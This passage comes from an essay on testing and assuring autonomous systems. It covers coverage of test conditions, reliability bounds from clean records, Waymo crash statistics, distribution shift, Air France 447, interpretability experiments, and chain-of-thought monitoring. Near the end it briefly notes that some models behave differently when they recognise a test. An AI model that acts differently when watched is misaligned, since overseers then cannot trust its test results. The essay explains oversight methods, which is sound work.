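Developers can apply the count to training data as well. Kuhn and colleagues describe a simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Checking one factor at a time would not reveal this gap, because both kinds of weather and both kinds of road appear in the data. Developers can also compare the combinations in the training data with those in a new environment to see whether a model may do worse there. These measures help find gaps, but even if the data cover every triple, the network may not handle every image in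 each class.

### Weighting trials by how often conditions occur

A set of trials that is good for finding faults may be bad for estimating how often a system will fail. A covering array, for example, deliberately includes rare conditions about as often as common ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7%.

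Wiesbrock proposes giving every class of conditions a probability, then using those probabilities to draw the trials or to reweight the results of existing ones. Because nobody can estimate the probability of every combination directly, the modeller specifies how common each level is and describes the main dependencies, such as warmer weather in summer, and an algorithm computes the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates this with a model of the track, signals and weather for automatic trains.

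The number of trials then follows from ordinary statistics:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed failure rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,600 trials.

This method uses a weaker uniformity hypothesis, which suits learned systems better. Two photographs in one class no longer need to produce the same result, but the failure rate should be the same throughout the class. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources. He argues that a rough model is better than none, and reports that rough models did significantly better than combinatorial samples in his experiments.

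That seems right for estimating average performance in a familiar environment. But testers of a new system may have little basis for estimating how likely each condition is, and an adversary can make a rare condition common. An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, the average roughly meets the requirement, even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the requirement to each group separately.

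### Simulation and automated search

In a simulator, the drone's testers can set conditions they cannot arrange outdoors, such as snow with a 12-metre-per-second wind. They can also run the 15,625 or more trials needed for groups of six without breaking any drones. The Department of Defense expects simulations that run faster than real time to examine trillions of scenarios. It also recommends running the system's actual software inside the simulator and automatically varying both the surroundings and the machine's imperfections, such as sensor noise.

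A simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If they left out sea spray, no number of simulated flights will show how spray on the lens affects the crack detector. Simulated images may also differ from real photographs in ways that people overlook but a network responds to. As a result, the detector may fail in simulation on a badly drawn shadow that it would never meet in service, or pass because simulated cracks are cleaner than real ones.

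Testers can check for this gap by repeating some simulated trials with a real drone. The Department advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. For example, a simulated drone might always drift 20 cm in a strong wind, while the real one usually drifts 10 cm and occasionally a metre. The averages could match even though only the real drone would hit the bridge. Even close agreement supports the simulation only for conditions similar to those in the real flights, so the Department treats simulation as a complement to live trials.

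Testers can also let a program choose the next simulated trial. They score each flight by how close it came to failure, such as the drone's smallest distance from a wall. The program changes the wind, light or route slightly, keeps the changes that reduce the distance, and repeats until the drone crashes or time runs out. Other programs look for conditions where a system's behaviour changes quickly, which may mark the edge of safe operation. In another study that NIST summarises, Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) tested an industrial vision-based control system for vehicles. Their search algorithm found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than a baseline search.

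Automated search works best when near-failures indicate which changes bring the system closer to failure. If a drone passes closer to a wall as the wind rises, the program can search for a collision by raising the wind further. It has no such guidance towards the fault at 500 cm, because the drone behaves normally at 499 and 501. The program also cannot search factors that the simulator lacks. The failures it finds do not give a failure rate, because the search favours conditions likely to cause failure.

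### Proving selected properties

Formal verification can cover every case in a mathematical description of a system. In *model checking*, a program examines every state that a finite model can reach and reports any that violates a stated property. In *theorem proving*, engineers use software to construct a proof that a design meets its specification. Model checking is particularly useful when the order of events matters. If the model of the drone is simple enough, a computer can check every possible order of ten events, which is far too many to cover with test flights.

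Such a proof covers only the property that engineers state. For example, they could prove that the drone's stopping function never returns "keep flying" for a distance of 100 cm or less. This holds for every possible number, because the function returns "keep flying" only when the number is above 100. However, the drone will still stop in mid-air at 500 cm. To find that fault, the engineers would have to state a second property, that the drone continues whenever the wall is more than 100 cm away. A verification program would then report 500 as a counterexample.

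The proof also concerns the number the function receives, which may be wrong. If the sensor looks through a glass panel and reports 300 cm when the glass is 50 cm away, the function will correctly return "keep flying" and the drone will hit the glass. Engineers could add the sensor to the model, but they would then need to describe accurately how it responds to glass, rain and dirt. The Department warns that formal methods can become too expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

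With learned components, it is also hard to state the property that needs to be proved. Engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular photograph will alter a network's answer, but they cannot prove that the network recognises cracks, because that task has no written specification.

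## What a clean test record proves, and when it stops applying

Developers often put a system into service based on a *clean record*, a series of trials or hours of use in which nobody saw a failure. A clean record can only put an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, and that limit is usually higher than people expect. It does not show that the system never fails, because the trials cannot cover every condition.

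### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose the inspection drone fails on a fraction *p* of its flights, and the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance that a single flight goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* flights all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A drone that fails on 1% of flights will get through 50 flights without a failure about 60% of the time, so 50 clean flights are hardly evidence against a 1% failure rate. It would get through 299 flights without a failure less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 299 clean flights has fairly good reason to think that the rate is below 1%.

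To find the number of trials in general, testers choose a level of confidence *C*, such as 95%, and require that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of clean trials needed at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*p*.

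| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1 |

A record of 2,995 flights without a failure is consistent with up to ten expected failures in the next 10,000 flights. The true failure rate could also be far lower, or even zero, and the record cannot show which.

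Here, "95% confidence" means that a drone with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test no more than one time in 20. If a buyer tested 20 designs that all had this rate, about one would have a clean record. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit.

Testers can also invalidate the calculation by discarding a series that contains a failure and starting again with the same drone. At a failure rate of 0.1%, they would have a better than even chance of getting a clean series of 2,995 flights within 14 attempts. They should count the failure instead, which raises the number of flights needed to support the same limit from 2,995 to about 4,740 if there is only one failure.

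### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aircraft have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that limit, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To support the limit at 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without such a failure, which would take 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft, or 340 years with a thousand.

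Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours of operation to appear, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would also give a very poor estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are usually too expensive to test on more than ten copies.

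Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently in service. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests take about as long as the flying they represent.

Another possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with results from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on an input had dropped from 98% to under 0.08% over six bug removals. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

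Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In a command-and-control system they examined, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the expected time to the next failure by a factor of less than four.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, quotes aviation industry guidance that set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could give the necessary confidence, and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient for a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> an hour.

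Such reliability may still be achievable. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent civil aircraft in service bore out the claims people had made for them beforehand. But it is hard to know in advance which claims will hold. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### The chance that a clean record continues

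An operator may want a more direct answer: after 1,000 clean hours, how likely are the next 1,000 to be clean as well? Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayes' rule, which combines an observer's earlier beliefs about the failure rate with the test results. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the earlier beliefs. After *t*<sub>0</sub> clean hours, the probability of at least *t* more is

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

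For an observer who starts with almost no knowledge, they set *a* to 1 and let *b* shrink to zero, which leaves

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours give an even chance of another thousand, but only one chance in 11 of another 10,000. A 95% chance of finishing a ten-hour job without a failure requires 190 clean hours first. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion without a failure.

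One could object that this way of representing ignorance is rather pessimistic, because it treats every failure rate, including very high ones, as equally plausible at the start. Setting *a* to one half, another standard choice, would give an even chance of running three times as long as the record. Littlewood and Strigini reply that no such adjustment can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

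Earlier evidence can help more. When *a* is 1, *b* acts as a number of clean hours that the observer grants before the test begins, and the system has an even chance of running for another *b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure. Suppose an engineer grants 10,000 hours because the design closely follows a trusted one, and then watches 1,000 clean hours. The system now has an even chance of running for another 11,000 hours, but only an eleventh of that figure came from the test. Someone who needs an even chance of another million hours, and can test for only a thousand, has to grant the other 999,000 before the test begins.

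So a high claim rests mostly on whatever justifies the credit, often the developer's success with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, an observer who began with no view of it should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in 12 that the next product misses its target. They also know of no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They conclude that a good development history and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

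### Modest targets

Many systems don't need a failure rate of one in a billion. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that testers can measure reliability well enough to be useful for some of these systems. He cites a figure of 4.61 million clean tests to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million. His team had automated the testing of a control algorithm already in use and could run 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would finish 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes.

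A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings has about 134 million possible inputs. The same computer could try them all in less than four hours, so the testers would not need statistics. But trying every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. Testing a program that takes two 32-bit numbers this way would take 57 million years.

Ashmore also shows why a rough figure is useful. Suppose a machine becomes dangerous if part C fails, or if its software and a mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails one time in 100 and part C one time in 100,000. Engineers sometimes assume an implausibly low failure rate for the software because they have no evidence for any other, which makes part C look like the main problem. If the evidence supports only one failure in 100 for the software, the software and backup could fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often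 as part C. The engineers should then work on the software or its backup first. An estimate within a factor of ten of the truth is good enough for this decision.

The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the evidence at licensing came from the development process, automated analysis of the code and intensive testing, but the tests were not a statistically representative sample of real demands. Experts agreed that this evidence supported a rate of only one failure in 1,000. Fortunately for the plant's owners, a second look at the wider safety case found that the weaker figure was sufficient. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed to support the original figure at 99% confidence.

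For systems that run continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore concedes is barely plausible. The tests also need an automatic way of recognising a wrong answer, and inputs that occur in the same proportions as in service.

### What driverless cars have now shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

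Driverless taxis have now covered almost that distance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. But Tucson.com's *Data* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The bound counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

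The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes, which happen more often. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies had to report even tiny scrapes and human drivers do not. Waymo cars without a driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate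 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes.

The same study found no fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, so cars that were no safer would still have had none about one time in three.

Waymo's latest figures also show no crashes with serious injury or death for its cars in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each city. The zero-failure bound shows that this same percentage should reassure residents of some of these cities more than others.

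| City | Miles (millions) | Highest rate consistent with no serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.347 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record alone supports a rate less than a third of the human one. Austin is borderline, because the two-sided intervals that researchers more often use would put its limit at 0.175, just above the human rate. In Atlanta, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of producing the same clean record. It is reasonable to expect cars that do well in four other cities to do well in Atlanta too, but the evidence for this comes from those other cities.

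Injuries may have fallen partly because many of the cars are empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. However, empty seats cannot explain the 82% fall in crashes in which an airbag opened, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

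Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics think it unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The study addresses the age of the cars fairly well, but not how Waymo would compare with a sober, attentive driver. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can draw attention away from unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

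The evidence shows that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo has driven most. It does not cover freeways, which both comparisons exclude, or driving in snow, since none of the cities gets much. It also does not cover other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that these companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash.

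### When service differs from the trials

The zero-failure bound assumes that the trials came from the same mix of conditions as service, that their outcomes were independent, and that the system has not changed. Engineers call it *distribution shift* when conditions in service differ from those in training or testing.

A modest change in operating conditions can push the failure rate above the limit inferred from testing. Suppose the inspection drone never fails in dry weather but fails on 2% of flights in rain. Its testers work in a region where it rains on 1% of flights. They have about a 55% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure, and would then conclude that the drone fails on fewer than 0.1% of flights. That is true in their region, where the rate is 0.02%. A buyer in a region where it rains on 40% of flights will see failures on 0.8% of flights, eight times the testers'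 limit.

According to Waymo's 2026 figures, its cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (about 52 crashes in 92 million miles) and 0.86 in Los Angeles (about 58 in 67 million). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Someone who used the Phoenix record to predict the Los Angeles rate would have predicted too low a rate.

Adjusting the prediction for how dangerous each city is for human drivers would not have worked well either. The human injury-crash rate is 28% higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, whereas Waymo's is 54% higher. San Francisco's human rate is more than three times that of Phoenix, yet Waymo's rate there is only 20% higher. Apparently, the cities that are hard for human drivers are not always hard for Waymo's cars. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo drove more of its Los Angeles miles recently, possibly with different software. Waymo's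 rate is still well below the human rate in all three cities, so the shift changes only the size of the benefit.

War is likely to produce larger shifts. UNIDIR's *Known Unknowns* (2021) describes conflict as so harsh, changeable and hostile that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as they did in testing.

### When the trials are not independent

The formula multiplies the chance of a clean record by 1 − *p* for every trial, which is valid only if each trial is a new, independent chance to fail. A deterministic program that passes on an input will normally pass on it again, so repeating that trial 1,000 times adds almost no evidence.

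Trials in similar conditions have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the drone's testers complete 3,000 clean flights by making 100 flights a day for 30 days, and that any failure would depend on the weather that day. The testers have sampled only 30 days of weather. At 95% confidence, the drone could still fail in the weather on up to 9.5% of days. If it fails on every flight on those days, its failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, nearly 100 times the limit for 3,000 independent flights. The testers would learn more by spreading the same 3,000 flights over 300 days.

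### When people change the mission

Sometimes the environment stays much the same but people find a new use for the system. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they began using the GBU-12 and developed new techniques for it. A long record of hits on buildings would not have shown how often the bomb would hit a moving vehicle.

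When a system's use changes, it needs new trials. Edwards Air Force Base's *F-35C targeting system guides weapon to moving target* describes a March 2017 trial in which an F-35C fighter hit a small moving pickup truck with a specially built GBU-12. The aircraft's software had new logic for deciding when to release a bomb against a moving target. By the zero-failure bound alone, one hit shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Engineers can learn much more by calculating how a bomb falls and turns, because the physics is the same for a truck and a building.

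The Department expects people to adapt autonomous systems in the same way, but with operators giving the systems less help. A pilot who drops a bomb in a new way can notice that it tends to fall behind the target and correct the next drop. An autonomous vehicle built for American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings. A surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite may have to fly where an enemy is jamming the signal. Both have to adapt by themselves, so testers have to find out whether they can.

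### When the system changes

A software update can remove one fault and introduce another. Littlewood observes that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that earlier results are no evidence about the latest repair. Littlewood cautiously suggests treating the repaired program as new and counting only the clean running since the repair. A developer who repairs the drone's software after 2,900 clean flights would have to start counting again from zero.

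Few developers can follow this rule strictly, and doing so discards useful evidence when a change is small. Waymo combines the mileage from all its software versions, partly because dividing it would leave too few miles for each. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the service as a whole, which is Waymo's stated purpose, but it gives weaker support for a prediction about next month's version.

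Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles in four cities by December 2025, and added about 92 million in the same cities over the next six months, or 3.5 million a week. At that pace, a new version would have to drive for about four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show, from its own record, that it was no worse than human drivers. If Waymo released a version every month, none would build up much of a record on this measure. Waymo therefore assesses each version before release with other methods, including simulation, and explains why it considers the version safe in a document called a safety case.

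Some systems also change without an update, because they go on learning in service. The Department describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The vehicle might then avoid bare earth that it crossed safely in its trials. Such a system can also lose skills it rarely uses, including the response to a rare emergency. The Department regards test results for these systems as only a snapshot. AI agents can change similarly through stored memories. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

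### When every copy has the same flaw

A large fleet builds up operating hours quickly, so its record can support a claim of a low average failure rate. But an average does not show whether failures will come one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of 4,000 taxis has a one-in-4,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one taxi stops each day and the company sends a tow truck. If they all come from one software fault triggered by a particular date, every taxi might stop on the same day once in 11 years. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a clean record of ten years would give no warning. The F-22s that lost their navigation together near the date line had a flaw of this kind.

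Even where a fleet has a clean crash record, a flaw can be serious enough to restrict its service. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. According to Tucson.com, federal data showed no incidents involving Waymo cars and freeway construction in Phoenix.

Separate teams can write different versions of the software so that the versions check each other, but Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which such versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The teams tended to make similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others. Suppose two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail on the same input once in a million. But if all the failures come from the hardest 1% of inputs, and each version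 independently fails on a tenth of those, both will fail together once in 10,000 inputs, which is 100 times as often.

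## How design can make a system's behaviour visible to its operators

A clean record covers only the conditions in which the system ran, so an operator facing new conditions needs other information to predict its behaviour. Transparency can help, and designers can provide it in several ways, each of which helps with a different prediction. The table gives examples for the inspection drone.

| What the designers provide | Example | What the operator can predict | What it leaves out |
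|---|---|---|---|
| A simple rule | "Stops within a metre of a wall" | The response at any distance | Sensor errors, and exceptions in the code |
| A display of mode and next action | "Returning to base in 20 seconds" | The next few seconds or minutes | What would make the drone change mode |
| Stated confidence | "Crack, 90% sure" | How often such answers are wrong | Which of them are wrong |
| An explanation after the fact | A photograph with the decisive areas highlighted | Similar cases, if the explanation is accurate | Cases that depend on other features |
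| Documented limits | "Misses cracks in low winter sun" | Failures the developer knows about | All other failures |
| Written reasoning | A language model's notes on which span to inspect next | What the model is about to do in this task | Anything the model does not write down |

Operators can easily read too much into a system's stated confidence. A crack detector is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on nine in ten of the photographs it marks 90%. But this is an average over the photographs that the developers used to check it. Suppose one in seven of the test photographs marked 90% showed wet concrete, and the detector was right on 95% of the dry ones and 60% of the wet ones. It would be right on 90% overall and pass the check. On a rainy coast, where nearly all the concrete is wet, it would be right on only a little over 60% of the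 photographs it marked 90%. The image classifiers that labelled static as animals did so with almost complete confidence, so a high figure does not rule out an error on a strange input.

Documentation can also be too long to use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report for its Gemini 4 Argon language model. A specialist can learn a lot from the report, but few people will read it before giving the model a task.

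### Air France 447

Displays of a system's current state are the most familiar kind of transparency, and an airliner has dozens of them. In its 2012 final report on Air France Flight 447, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described how the displays failed to make the aircraft's state clear to a trained crew.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, for about a minute at most. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilots noticed they had lost their speed readings, but they received no message that the computers had found the speeds unreliable. The BEA concluded that the crew could not connect the messages they did receive with what they were seeing.

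The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. To recover, the pilot had to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It stopped because the computers treated their readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. Anyone who judged by the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

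Other instruments made this harder to understand. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thought this could have made the crew believe their actions were right. No instrument directly showed the wings' angle to the oncoming air, and the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring one. The crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

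Most of these signals followed a defensible rule. For instance, it is reasonable to ignore an angle reading when the air seems to be barely moving. But the designers had not allowed for a pilot who would treat the silence as evidence. Testers will not find this kind of problem if they check a display only while the sensors are working, so they need to include sensor failures in their trials and ask pilots what they think the aircraft is doing.

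### Asking people to predict the system

Researchers can test directly whether a transparent design works. In *forward simulation*, they show people an input, ask what the system will do with it, and compare the answers with what the system does.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this test in experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Within each experiment, everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the description of the model differed. For some participants, the model was described as using two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others as using all eight. Half of each group could also see the arithmetic, such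 as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other half saw a "black box" that gave only the price.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The rest practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of 12 new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the arithmetic of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best, as a designer would hope. But this benefit depended on the model being simple. People who could see the arithmetic of the eight-fact model guessed its predictions less well than those with a black box.

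The last apartment tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's arithmetic had the information to spot this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

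Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. A screen full of numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. Their earlier guesses of the model's prediction may also have influenced them. People who understood the model had correctly guessed that it would predict a high price. Those with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they had guessed a lower price. Their own estimates stayed nearer to that lower price and were more accurate as a result.

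Two later experiments support this account. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before seeing any model, and those who later saw the arithmetic corrected the mistake about as well as those who did not. In the other, with 800 people, those who saw the arithmetic did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message in red also pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

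A designer could copy both remedies by asking operators for their own judgement first and by flagging unusual inputs. Flagging is harder in service. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had chosen them, but a drone's software would have to detect an odd photograph by itself, and it may miss exactly the conditions that nobody listed. Asking for a judgement first also becomes less useful over time, because an operator who has learned to think like the system is a less independent check on it. In a pilot study, people who had seen the model's simple arithmetic began to give estimates close to the model's before they saw its price, apparently because they had learned its rule.

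The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50 for a short task, and the model they used was much simpler than most systems in service. Professional operators might make better use of the arithmetic. Still, the experiments show that predicting a system's output and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills. Operators need both, and a design that improves one can weaken the other.

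On ordinary apartments, participants with any version of the model made better estimates than those without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model's price. But for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model did best.

### Feeling able to predict

Operators decide how closely to watch a system partly by how predictable it seems. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure this perception. Respondents rate six statements on a seven-point scale, and the score is the average of their ratings.

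The questionnaire divides the feeling into three facets. *Epistemic* predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system's behaviour to know what it will do. *Aleatory* predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently and for identifiable reasons. *Effective* predictability is the overall feeling of being able to tell how the system will respond. The first two correspond to epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in a forecast.

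Schuff and colleagues developed their questionnaire from interviews and 60 candidate statements, then cut down and reworded the statements with help from six specialists and 25 members of the public. They then asked 200 people to rate a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Five versions of the system differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the examples were. Scores differed between versions, as they should if the questionnaire works, and the version accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The scores did not reflect some of the smaller differences between versions.

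The three facets were much harder to separate. Their scores correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90, so people who gave a high rating on one nearly always gave high ratings on the others. The researchers accept that a single average is usually enough, but the correlations suggest that people do not readily distinguish a system they need to see more of from one that is partly random. Operators should make that distinction, because only the first kind of system will become easier to predict with experience.

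The second study compared the feeling with actual ability, using another 200 people and a real program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The program adds up scores for individual words, so it makes regular mistakes, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's answers, half of them wrong, then predicted its answers to new sentences.

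Six groups of 25 people received different kinds of explanation. Some saw the important words highlighted, some saw a bar chart of each word's importance, and some saw neither. Half of the groups could also type in their own sentences, although about a fifth of the people with this option never used it. Two more groups received no explanations and saw versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores.

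| Change to the system | Feeling of being able to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words instead of a bar chart | Rose | No significant change |
| Random noise in the word scores | No significant change | Fell |

The highlighting and the bar chart contained the same information, so the first result is a warning to designers who choose an interface by asking users which they find clearer. The second result is more worrying for operators because people did not notice that the system had become harder to predict. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. People rating the coloured shapes had no opinion of their own to rely on, and they did notice inconsistency.

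Across all 200 participants, the feeling had almost no correlation with the number of correct predictions (0.05). The paper also reports a statistical model that adjusted for trust, time taken and other factors. In that model, people with higher scores made somewhat more correct predictions, while people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. The adjusted result suggests that the questionnaire scores are related to the ability to predict the program, but a supervisor could not judge from an operator's rating alone whether the operator can predict the system.

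With 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations, but other evidence is consistent with its result. Schuff and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis by Haag, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in how well people performed tasks with AI support. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which users preferred and trusted one decision aid even though they did worse with it than with another.

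### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An AI agent short of disk space might write that it will delete some old backups, and then delete them. A person or monitoring program that reads this in time can stop the deletion. Few other kinds of transparency give such specific warning of an action that nobody thought to test.

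OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. According to Mowshowitz, Google's safety report on Argon describes such monitoring as one of the company's most effective techniques.

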